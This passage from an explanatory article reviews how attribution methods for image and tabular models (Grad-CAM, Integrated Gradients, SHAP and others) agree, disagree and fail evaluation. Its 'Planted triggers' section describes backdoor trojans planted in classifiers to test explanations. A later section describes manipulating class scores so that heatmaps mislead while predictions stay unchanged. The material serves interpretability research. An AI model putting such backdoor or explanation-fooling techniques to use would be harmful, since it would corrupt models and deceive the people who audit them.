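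Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are. A good test should give stable scores when the input or the weights change slightly, and different scores when they change drastically. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test's reliability was between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 combinations of data, network and methods. The improvements were modest, with Efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74 and Smooth MPRT between 0.53 and 0.69. The output of every attribution method changed to some degree when the network became random, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version of the test. None came close to the ideal score, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the epsilon rule of LRP ranked slightly below random noise.

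## How much do the methods agree when agreement is measured?

Two attribution maps can agree almost perfectly by one measure and hardly at all by another, so published agreement figures depend on the measure. They also depend on whether researchers compared two methods on one model or one method on two models.

### Measures of agreement

Pearson correlation compares the attributions themselves. It is 1 if one map is a scaled copy of the other, and around 0 if they have no linear relationship. Spearman correlation first replaces each attribution with its rank, so it compares only the order of the features.

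Many users care only about the most important features. Top-k overlap lists the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions in each map and calculates the share that appear on both lists:

$$\frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Sign agreement is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if both maps give it the same sign. For images, researchers often use intersection over union (IoU). They mark the pixels above a threshold in each map, then divide the area marked in both maps by the area marked in at least one. The structural similarity index (SSIM) from the randomization tests compares two maps patch by patch.

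A 4 by 4 image is enough to make these measures contradict each other:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 9 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Measure | Agreement between A and B |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all 16 pixels | 0.08 |
| Pearson correlation, top-left four pixels only | −1 |
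| Pearson correlation, averages of 2 by 2 blocks | 1 |
| Spearman correlation, all 16 pixels | 0.96 |
| Top-k overlap, $k = 2$ | 0 |
| Top-k overlap, $k = 4$ | 1 |
| IoU, pixels above 5 | 0 |
| IoU, pixels above 0 | 1 |
| SSIM, averaged over four separate 2 by 2 patches | about 0.5 |

Both maps have a bright patch in the top-left corner, and their block averages are identical (5, 0, 0 and 0), but within the patch they are exact opposites. The blank area raises some of the agreement scores. SSIM is −1 in the top-left block and 1 in each of the three blank blocks, and the Spearman correlation is high mainly because the same twelve pixels rank last in both maps.

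A noisy background has the opposite effect. If two maps have the same brightest 5 percent of pixels, in the same order, but rank all the other pixels independently at random, their Spearman correlation is only about 0.14. The two heatmaps will still look the same if those other pixels are all faint.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They usually meant that the top features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs. All but one thought that attribution values were not comparable between methods.

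The researchers then compared six methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients (IG), LIME and Kernel SHAP. They did not include Grad-CAM. The four datasets were a table of criminal defendants (COMPAS), a table of loan applicants (German Credit), news sentences sorted by topic (AG News) and photographs.

| Data and model | Features | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 7 columns | Rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants in 10 of 15 pairs of methods |
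| German Credit, neural network and logistic regression | 20 columns | Generally lower than for COMPAS |
| AG News, LSTM | About 44 words per sentence | Same feature in the same place among the top 11: under 10 percent for most pairs |
| Photographs, ResNet-18, LIME and Kernel SHAP | Regions | Rank correlation 0.90, top-k overlap 0.95 |
| Photographs, ResNet-18, IG and SmoothGrad | Pixels | Rank correlation 0.001 |

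Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may get worse as the number of features grows. Part of this trend would occur even with random rankings. For COMPAS they compared the top five of seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71 percent of their features on average. For news sentences, two random lists of 11 words would share only about 25 percent. The 61 percent overlap between the gradient and Gradient × Input on news is therefore well above chance, but 61 percent on COMPAS would be below chance. If a match also requires the same rank, random rankings would agree about 14 percent of the time on COMPAS and 2 percent on news.

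On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with IG, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Only the methods in the second pair multiply by the input. Han and colleagues found the same two groups with their life-expectancy model.

In a separate study, 25 academics and practitioners each saw five pairs of conflicting or partly conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant with the highest rank correlation between the two explanations. Even so, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 percent of their answers. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they often chose a method for its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that involved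 it, and Gradient × Input in 7 percent of those that involved it.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm or one with good documentation. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper is often quoted as finding that 86 percent of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, but that figure is 12 of these 14 people.

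### Why similar pictures can have low correlations

The correlation of 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad may be compatible with Ancona and colleagues' observation that gradient-based maps often look surprisingly similar. People looking at a heatmap mostly notice where the bright areas are, while a rank correlation gives equal weight to every pixel, including the faint ones.

Measured agreement can also depend on whether the scores keep their signs. Suppose two pixels both have a gradient of 2, but one is 0.5 above the baseline and the other is 0.5 below it. SmoothGrad might give both pixels a score of about 2, while IG might give them 1 and −1. If the ranking keeps the signs, IG puts the two pixels at opposite ends, but a heatmap of absolute values shows them as equally bright with either method.

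Scale may not be the only reason LIME and Kernel SHAP agree much more than IG and SmoothGrad do. LIME and Kernel SHAP are nearly the same regression with different weights, whereas IG and SmoothGrad measure different things. The regions also came from the dataset's object outlines, so many photographs probably had only a few regions to rank. A fairer test of scale would sum the IG and SmoothGrad scores within each region and then correlate the totals.

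In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) looked for differences between maps that seem alike. They trained three convolutional networks to recognise malaria-infected cells in blood smear images, then compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, and IG with GradientSHAP. For each pair, they rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and marked pixels where the difference was more than one standard deviation above its average.

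Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both produced soft blobs, but the areas where they differed were large and connected. With EfficientNet-B0, they agreed on the centre of the parasite and disagreed near its outer boundary. With ResNet-18, they disagreed mainly inside the parasite. The differences between IG and GradientSHAP were scattered over the image like noise. These two methods differ only in their baselines and random sampling, so baselines and sampling alone can produce scattered differences.

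These difference maps show where two methods disagree but not how much. The threshold depends on the differences themselves, so even if two maps never differed by more than 0.01, the largest differences would still be marked. The paper reports rank correlations above 0.9, but these compare Grad-CAM maps before and after adding mild noise to the image, so they measure the stability of one method, not its agreement with another.

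### One method on different models

If two networks rely on different parts of an image, accurate attribution maps for them should differ, so low agreement between models does not necessarily mean the attribution method is faulty. Two methods applied to the same model, however, are at least describing the same calculation.

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) examined networks that predict how authentic people think AI-generated images look. They trained a small set of new layers on top of each of six pretrained networks, ten times per network, with different random seeds and data splits. They mainly used Grad-CAM, comparing its explanations across the ten versions of each network and then between networks.

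Within a network, the maps were very stable. The average correlation was 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. But the pretrained layers never changed, so the feature maps were the same every time and only their weights could vary. Training the whole network from different seeds could produce less similar maps. The level of agreement also depended on the measure. For ResNet152, the correlation was 0.99, but the IoU of the brightest 5 percent of pixels was only 0.77.

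Between networks, the Grad-CAM correlations were mostly low to moderate, although they were high for some images. The researchers averaged each network's ten maps before comparing networks, so differences between seeds can't explain much of the disagreement. They also masked patches of several sizes and measured how the prediction changed. The resulting maps had correlations near zero between networks, except for the two VGG networks, where the correlation was 0.35.

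Evidence other than the maps suggests that some of the networks had learned different things. People's ratings of authenticity were closely related to their ratings of image quality. After the researchers accounted for quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity, while the other four networks' predictions still had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps also differed from the others, so at least part of the disagreement between these maps may reflect a real difference between the networks.

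Models that make the same prediction can also have different explanations. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, then compared the models' SHAP values on examples where all five predicted the same class. The Spearman correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models but 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

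When one tree-based model and the logistic regression both rated defendants high-risk, the tree-based model gave the most weight to prior convictions and the logistic regression gave the most to age. Thackshanaramana attributes such differences mainly to the type of model, since a linear model can't represent interactions that trees can. But the study computed SHAP values with an exact algorithm for trees and with Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so the choice of estimator may explain some of the difference. The models also agreed only on the class, so one could have given a probability of 51 percent and the other 99 percent.

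In a second experiment, which added neural networks, the average correlation between two neural networks was 0.55, hardly more than the 0.51 between a neural network and either of the other types. The type of model therefore seems to matter less for neural networks than the paper's title suggests. The study also reports a correlation of exactly 1 between tree-based XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds. XGBoost's default settings involve little or no randomness, so these models were probably identical.

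### Stability depends on the method and the measure

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that researchers need to name the attribution method when they describe one network's explanations as more stable than another's. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, when training also adjusts the pretrained layers. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning.

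| Network | LayerCAM: IoU | LayerCAM: Pearson | Grad-CAM++: IoU | Grad-CAM++: Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |

By IoU, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting base their argument on this reversal, but changing the measure produces a larger one in their table. Ranking the networks by Pearson correlation instead of IoU completely reverses the order for both methods and moves ResNet50V2 from last to first. Anyone reporting stability therefore needs to state the measure as well as the method.

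The threshold may be one reason for the overlap. The researchers marked every pixel above 20 percent of the map's range, which can cover a large area. Two regions that each cover 80 percent of an image have an IoU of at least 0.6 wherever they are, even if the patterns inside them are unrelated.

### Are the methods answering the same question?

Sarpong and Commey argue that many reported disagreements come from mathematical choices that users rarely see. An attribution depends on how the method represents missing features, what it uses as the baseline, which path it follows, how it alters the input and what quantity it passes back through the network. If two methods make different choices, Sarpong and Commey think asking which is correct is usually "ill-posed", because each is correct under its own assumptions.

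In the investment example from the beginning, sensitivities and contributions rank the two investments in opposite orders, yet both describe the model correctly. It would be a mistake for a study to count this disagreement as a failure of either method.

Before concluding that two maps conflict, it is worth checking several things:

- **The output.** Both maps should explain the same class, and both should use either its score or its probability.
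- **The features.** One map may score pixels and the other regions. With IG, a user can add up the pixel attributions in each region before comparing them with region scores from SHAP.
- **The baseline and the value function.** IG with a black baseline and SHAP with replacement patches from other photographs explain differences from different starting points. Marginal and conditional SHAP values can differ even if the background data are the same.

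The methods can still disagree after these checks. IG and the Shapley value can divide an interaction differently even with the same output, features and baseline. Kernel SHAP's estimates also vary between runs because of sampling error, not different assumptions.

The argument also doesn't imply that every method is equally suitable for every purpose. How the score would change if a particular patch turned grey is a question with a definite answer, which anyone can test by running the network. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report their assumptions along with the heatmap, which would at least let readers see what question the heatmap answers.

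### Finding where explanations agree

GRANITE, the method by Herbinger and colleagues, is designed to reduce disagreement by locating its source and splitting the data into regions. It can compare a feature's effect when only that feature is known with its effect when all the others are known too. These two effects differ only if the feature interacts with others. GRANITE then splits the data like a decision tree, choosing the splits that reduce this difference most. The Shapley value averages over these two cases and those in between, so reducing the difference also tends to bring Shapley values closer to both effects.

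Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals. Demand peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the effect of the hour depended on the type of day. Separating working days from other days removed much of the disagreement. For a neural network, a single split left 26 percent of the original disagreement between the two effects on new data, and three levels of splits left 3 percent. Across all the models and comparisons, including those of marginal with conditional explanations, 2 to 16 percent remained after three levels.

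Three levels can produce up to eight regions, each with its own explanation. If effects change gradually, GRANITE may need many more regions, which makes the result harder to understand. Herbinger and colleagues applied it only to tabular data. A photograph's pixels have no obvious equivalent of "working day", although they suggest the approach could work with higher-level concepts.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the model, treating the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control during training. This may be useful if people need consistent explanations, but agreement produced deliberately by training is no longer independent support for those explanations. A model could achieve it by becoming more nearly linear.

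Thackshanaramana proposes a warning score, the average correlation between the explanations that several models give for the same prediction. A fifth model's explanation agreed with those of four other models 89.2 percent of the time when the four models' score was above 0.7, but only 34.1 percent of the time when it was below 0.5. The score can identify predictions whose explanations depend heavily on the choice of model, but developers have to train several models to calculate it.

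### What averaging can repair

Averaging maps is best at reducing random error. If ten runs of Kernel SHAP use independent samples and have no systematic error, averaging them divides the variance of the estimates by ten. SmoothGrad relies on the same principle.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the maps share. If every method uses a black baseline and gives black pixels a score of zero, the average is also zero. Averaging can also hide a conflict. One data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. If the attributions were 0.4 and −0.4, their average would be 0, and the bankruptcy would seem irrelevant.

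Averaging can also produce a map that matches none of the methods' maps. The average of the two 4 by 4 maps is 5 in each of the top-left pixels. This preserves the block average, on which the maps agree, but replaces both diagonal patterns with a uniform patch. Averaging a gradient map with an IG map is even harder to justify, because the first measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 doesn't give their values the same meaning.

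Averaging models is different from averaging methods. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of 60 networks, ten of each type. The combined prediction had a correlation of 0.73 with people's authenticity ratings, compared with an average of 0.64 for networks of the best type. They then explained the combined prediction by masking patches of the image. Because the drop in an average prediction is the average of the individual drops, this gives the same map as averaging the 60 separate masking maps before any rescaling. IG and Shapley values also have this property if all the networks share a baseline, since both methods satisfy linearity. The averaged map therefore explains the combined model, but it may not describe what any one of the 60 networks does.

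## Does agreement between maps show that they are correct?

People who compare heatmaps often treat agreement as confirmation. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Several attribution methods mark the same region of the image.
2. They would rarely do so unless the network had used that region.
3. So the network probably used it.

Anyone can check whether the maps overlap. The difficult part is the claim that the methods would rarely agree by mistake.

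Suppose a method marks a region in 80 percent of the cases where the network used it and in 20 percent of the cases where it didn't, and both cases are equally likely beforehand. A single map that marks the region raises the probability that the network used it from 50 to 80 percent. Three such maps raise it to 98 percent, but only if the methods make their mistakes independently. If all three always produce the same map, the probability stays at 80 percent. If the region has a strong outline that all three methods mark whether or not the network used it, the probability stays at 50 percent.

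Attribution methods often make the same mistakes. In a ReLU network, Gradient × Input and the epsilon rule of LRP are the same calculation. The randomization tests also showed that some maps keep an object's outline even when the weights are random. To find out whether methods also agree on the wrong region in trained networks, researchers need cases where they already know which region is correct.

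### Image grids

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built such cases from grids of four photographs. They used ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence, and asked each method to explain the score for the class in one cell. The localization score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that cell:

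$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

In the simplest test, the Grid Pointing Game, the network processes the whole grid as one image, so attribution outside the correct cell isn't necessarily a mistake. When a grid contained two breeds of dog, Occlusion highlighted both dogs when explaining the score for one breed, and the second dog had in fact affected that score.

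A stricter test called DiFull removes this ambiguity. It runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classifier, so the other three cells can't affect its score. The top-left and bottom-right cells contain different photographs of the same class, such as two butterflies. A map for the top-left butterfly is certainly wrong if it also marks the bottom-right one.

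At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all marked both cells, so four methods agreed on a region that had no influence on the score. They calculate their weights in different ways, and Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM don't use gradients. But all four give each feature map a single weight, a weakness that Taimeskhanov and colleagues pointed out, so a map that detects butterflies highlights them wherever they appear. LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, marked only the right one.

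Methods based on input gradients had almost perfect scores in DiFull, but they would pass even if their maps were meaningless inside the right cell, because the gradient is exactly zero in any cell that has no connection to the output. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't check the attributions within the right cell.

In the Grid Pointing Game, the same methods did poorly when they scored the pixels, with positive attributions nearly as common outside the right cell as inside it. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a later version of the study, reports the same trends in deeper networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152. LRP could do better than all the other methods there, but only with carefully chosen rules.

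### What happens at the same layer?

Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer and explains only the few layers that follow, while Integrated Gradients (IG) usually starts from the pixels and explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. At the last layer, IG and Gradient × Input located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage had come from explaining fewer layers.

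For ResNet-18, one of the two networks in the original study, agreement between the maps is almost unavoidable. The network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so all three methods perform the same calculation at the last convolutional layer. The other network, VGG-11, ends in several fully connected layers, so the formulas don't guarantee that the maps will match.

Even so, IG's pixel maps contain some of the same information as Grad-CAM's coarse maps. Rao and colleagues blurred the IG maps and checked whether the two methods did well on the same grids. On VGG-11, the rank correlation between their localization scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80 with a blur 129 pixels wide. On ResNet-18, it rose from 0.18 to 0.63. Each method gets one score per grid, so the correlations don't measure whether individual pixels agree, but the blurred maps also looked similar to Grad-CAM's.

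The maps remained similar on grids where Grad-CAM marked the wrong cells. The network may have been using something in those cells, which is possible in the Grid Pointing Game, and both methods found it. Or both methods may have made the same mistake.

Blurring didn't help every method equally. With Gradient × Input, the correlation on ResNet-18 never rose above 0.18. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which centres the values inside the network around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they added batch normalization to VGG-11, blurring no longer gave a systematic improvement there either. Whether two methods agree can therefore depend on a design choice that has little to do with what the network learned.

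### Planted triggers

Another way to know the answer is to plant a fault in the network. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted four trojans triggered by image patches. They pasted a 64 by 64 pixel patch into one in every 3,000 of the 224 by 224 pixel training images and changed the label. After training, the network classified images with a smiley emoji patch as "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time.

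They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images that contained a trigger patch and calculated the correlation between each map and the patch's true location. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only Occlusion beat it consistently on both ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Saliency maps, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two methods that remove or shuffle features did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but IG, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and Kernel SHAP did not.

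The test was easier than it could have been in one way, because the images already contained the trigger. Someone looking for an unknown fault might not have such an image. But the scoring was strict, because a map had to fill the entire patch to get a perfect score, while the network may have recognised the emoji by its mouth alone. A map that marked exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only about 0.48. Speckle also lowers the correlation, even if most of the attribution falls inside the patch.

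Occlusion may have done well because it measures how the score changes when part of the image is covered, and covering the trigger keeps the trojan from activating. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion can still miss very small or large features, and groups of features that work together.

A comparison that uses the same setting for every method may favour some of them. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that plain gradient methods depend on taking absolute values. It also found that methods related to Grad-CAM tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while methods related to IG did better with class scores.

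### Unknown spurious features

A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added such features to datasets and trained networks that demonstrably relied on them. They then tested whether attribution methods, explanations based on human concepts, and rankings of training examples would reveal the problem to someone who didn't know what to look for.

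None of these was effective when the user didn't know the spurious feature in advance, especially if the feature was hard to see, like a blurred background. A heatmap can highlight a mark in the corner of an image, but a blur has no specific location to highlight. Attribution methods also gave false alarms, suggesting that a network relied on a spurious feature when it didn't. If several methods give the same false alarm, their agreement makes it more convincing.

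*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features. It notes that the field has no agreed method for comparing explanations on this task, and proposes a method that works for all types. Both studies concern faults that the user doesn't know about in advance. The Grad-CAM experiment with doctors and nurses was probably an easier case, because anyone can recognise that a face or hair is a suspicious reason for calling someone a nurse.

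### Tests that remove pixels

Most networks have no planted answer to check a map against, so researchers often alter the image and measure how the network's output changes. A deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the ranking is good, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

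The best map on one test may not be the best on the other. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on a lawn, and the network's score is 8 points for at least one visible dog plus 2 points for a visible lawn.

| Order of regions | Scores during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A, dog B, lawn | 10, 10, 2, 0 | 5.5 | 0, 8, 8, 10 | 6.5 |
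| Dog A, lawn, dog B | 10, 10, 8, 0 | 7 | 0, 8, 10, 10 | 7 |

Deletion favours the map that ranks both dogs above the lawn, because the score stays high until both are gone. Insertion favours the map that ranks the lawn second, because the second dog adds nothing once the first is present. Both rankings describe the network correctly, but the first shows which regions to remove to lower the score, while the second shows which to add to raise it.

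The main objection, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that the network may be reacting to the unfamiliar damage rather than to the missing evidence. A blanked-out patch can also still influence the network through its shape and position, as Rao and colleagues point out. For example, a dog-shaped grey hole may still be recognizable as a dog.

One response is a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on what is left and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on damaged images, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But it may rely on different features from the original network. If the original recognised dogs by their collars, the new one could learn to use their ears, and its accuracy would hardly fall even though the map had correctly marked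 the collars. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since each combination of method and amount removed needs its own training run.

Researchers who test a map by removing the pixels it highlights can damage the image less by blurring those pixels instead, or they can cut connections inside the network, as DiFull does. Using the same kind of damage for every method makes the comparison only partly fair, because the damage still takes a different shape for each method. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM highlights takes out one large patch, while removing those that a gradient map highlights takes out thousands of scattered specks.

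### A benchmark across networks

If no test is perfect, it helps to know whether different tests rank the methods in a similar order. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 11 methods and six measures. It used ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The images were 5,000 photographs from ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, and the study used only those that the network had classified correctly.

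The table shows some ImageNet results for ResNet-50 from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. PIC measures how quickly the network regains its confidence as the highest-ranked regions of a blurred photograph become sharp again. Instability is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | PIC (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
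|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.724 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.621 | 0.773 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.401 | 0.363 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.624 | 0.000 |
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.402 | 0.477 |

Grad-CAM was the best of the 11 methods on insertion and the worst on deletion. Guided IG, a variant of IG that chooses a different path, was the best on deletion, but its insertion score was less than half of Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM's large blobs may restore the network's confidence quickly because they reveal a whole object at once, but they may also include many pixels that aren't necessary for the prediction.

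The rankings also changed with the network. Averaged over all image collections and measures, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and Occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad was near the bottom on ViT-Base. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was the best method for ImageNet photographs, according to the main paper, but the worst for CT scans.

The average ranks may be unreliable. The main paper gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but the supplement gives 4.50, which puts it behind Guided Backpropagation. The supplement also has identical numbers for PIC and a related measure, AIC, although the paper defines them differently. If the same result was counted twice, methods that do well on it, such as Grad-CAM, have better average ranks than they should. The disagreement between insertion and deletion doesn't depend on these averages.

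On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient had exactly the same insertion, deletion and PIC results for ViT-Base and CLIP. This is probably because, as with EfficientDet-D0, these models don't have ReLUs in the usual places, and without them Guided Backpropagation returns the plain gradient. A user who compared the two maps would see perfect agreement because both methods had computed the same thing.

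### Changing the gradients but not the predictions

Maps can also agree on something that has no effect on the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that the softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. If a network adds the same function $g(x)$ to every score,

$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } c,$$

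all the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every class score changes by the gradient of $g$.

The earlier network scores "dog" at 5 and "cat" at 3, which gives "dog" a probability of 88 percent. Suppose we add 10 times the brightness of one corner pixel to both scores. If that brightness is 0.5, the scores become 10 and 8, and the probability is still 88 percent. The gradient of each score at the corner rises by 10, so a saliency map and Gradient × Input both mark the corner, and IG with a black baseline gives it an extra 5 points. All three methods correctly explain the class score, but the corner does not affect the network's choice between dog and cat.

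*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this kind of attack on VGG-19. After the attack, heatmaps computed from the network's class scores marked the upper left corner for every class, while heatmaps computed from its probabilities didn't change.

Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network on purpose, so Srinivas and Fleuret asked why ordinary gradients look sensible at all. They suggest that a class score partly reflects how typical the image is of its class. If it does, the gradient shows which changes would make a picture more like a typical dog, which is not necessarily what separates dogs from cats. When they trained networks to match the distribution of the images more closely, the gradient maps became more structured, and when they weakened the match, the maps became less structured. These experiments support the idea but don't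 prove that ordinary training works this way. If it does, several gradient methods could agree on a dog's outline because dogs typically have that outline, even if the network tells dogs from cats by their fur.

The same problem affects removal tests that measure the drop in the class score. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise argues that gradients of the probabilities best capture a feature's effect on the classification. But when the network is almost certain, its probability barely responds to small changes, so these gradients become tiny. Using the difference between two class scores avoids this problem and also cancels $g$, but the user then has to choose which class to compare with.

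Maps can also change in other ways while the predictions stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two equivalent networks for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Gradient × Input and IG with a baseline of zero give different maps for the two, because zero means black in one and white in the other. Srinivas and Fleuret also cite four studies in which nearly identical images get very different maps, and one in which researchers altered the network itself to produce misleading maps. Each defence covers only some of these cases. Explaining probabilities protects against the added function, and a baseline that is black in both networks protects against the shifted pixel values. According to research cited by Kowsar and colleagues, networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images tend to have smoother gradients,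 which may make their maps harder to manipulate. Adding a second, similar method offers little protection, because the same change can distort both maps.

### What complete attributions can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that IG and SHAP can be no better than guessing for some questions about a model. The result is easy to overstate, so its conditions matter:

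- **The method** is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get.
- **The question** is how the output changes when one feature moves within a certain distance of its current value. For instance, would a higher income raise an applicant's score or lower it? The user has only the attributions for that one input.
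- **The baseline** includes values of the feature outside this range. A black image usually does.
- **The set of possible models** is rich enough. For both of the behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, it must contain every model that behaves that way inside the range and continues outside it in two linear pieces. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviours.

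Under these conditions, take any rule for answering the question from the attributions. Let $p_0$ be its chance of being right for the least favourable model with one behaviour, and $p_1$ the same for the other behaviour. Then

$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1.$$

A coin flip gives ½ + ½, so no rule can guarantee anything better.

Two single-feature models show why. Let $f(x) = x$ and $h(x) = \min(1.5x,\ 2 - x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input.

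| | Attribution from IG or SHAP | Gradient at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $h$ | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |

Raising the feature increases the first output and lowers the second, but the attributions are identical. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires it to receive the whole difference of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result by constructing models for which every complete and linear method gives the feature the same attribution. IG and SHAP can therefore agree perfectly without showing what a small change in the feature would do.

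IG and SHAP correctly attribute a rise of 1 from the baseline to the feature in both models, but the theorem is about a different question. It concerns the least favourable model, so these methods need not fail on every network, and a user who knows more about the model, for example that it is linear, may do much better. The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. The plain gradient can answer the theorem's question perfectly for sufficiently small changes, although it fails on the saturation example when the question is about contribution.

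Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more typical models. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction between 25 and 50 percent of the time, for certain baselines. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested two tasks on 20 examples from each dataset. One task was to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and the other was to find the features whose small changes affected the output most.

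SHAP and IG performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to chance. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features and tested ten at a time. People normally read a heatmap by region, but the experiment didn't test whether a whole marked region mattered.

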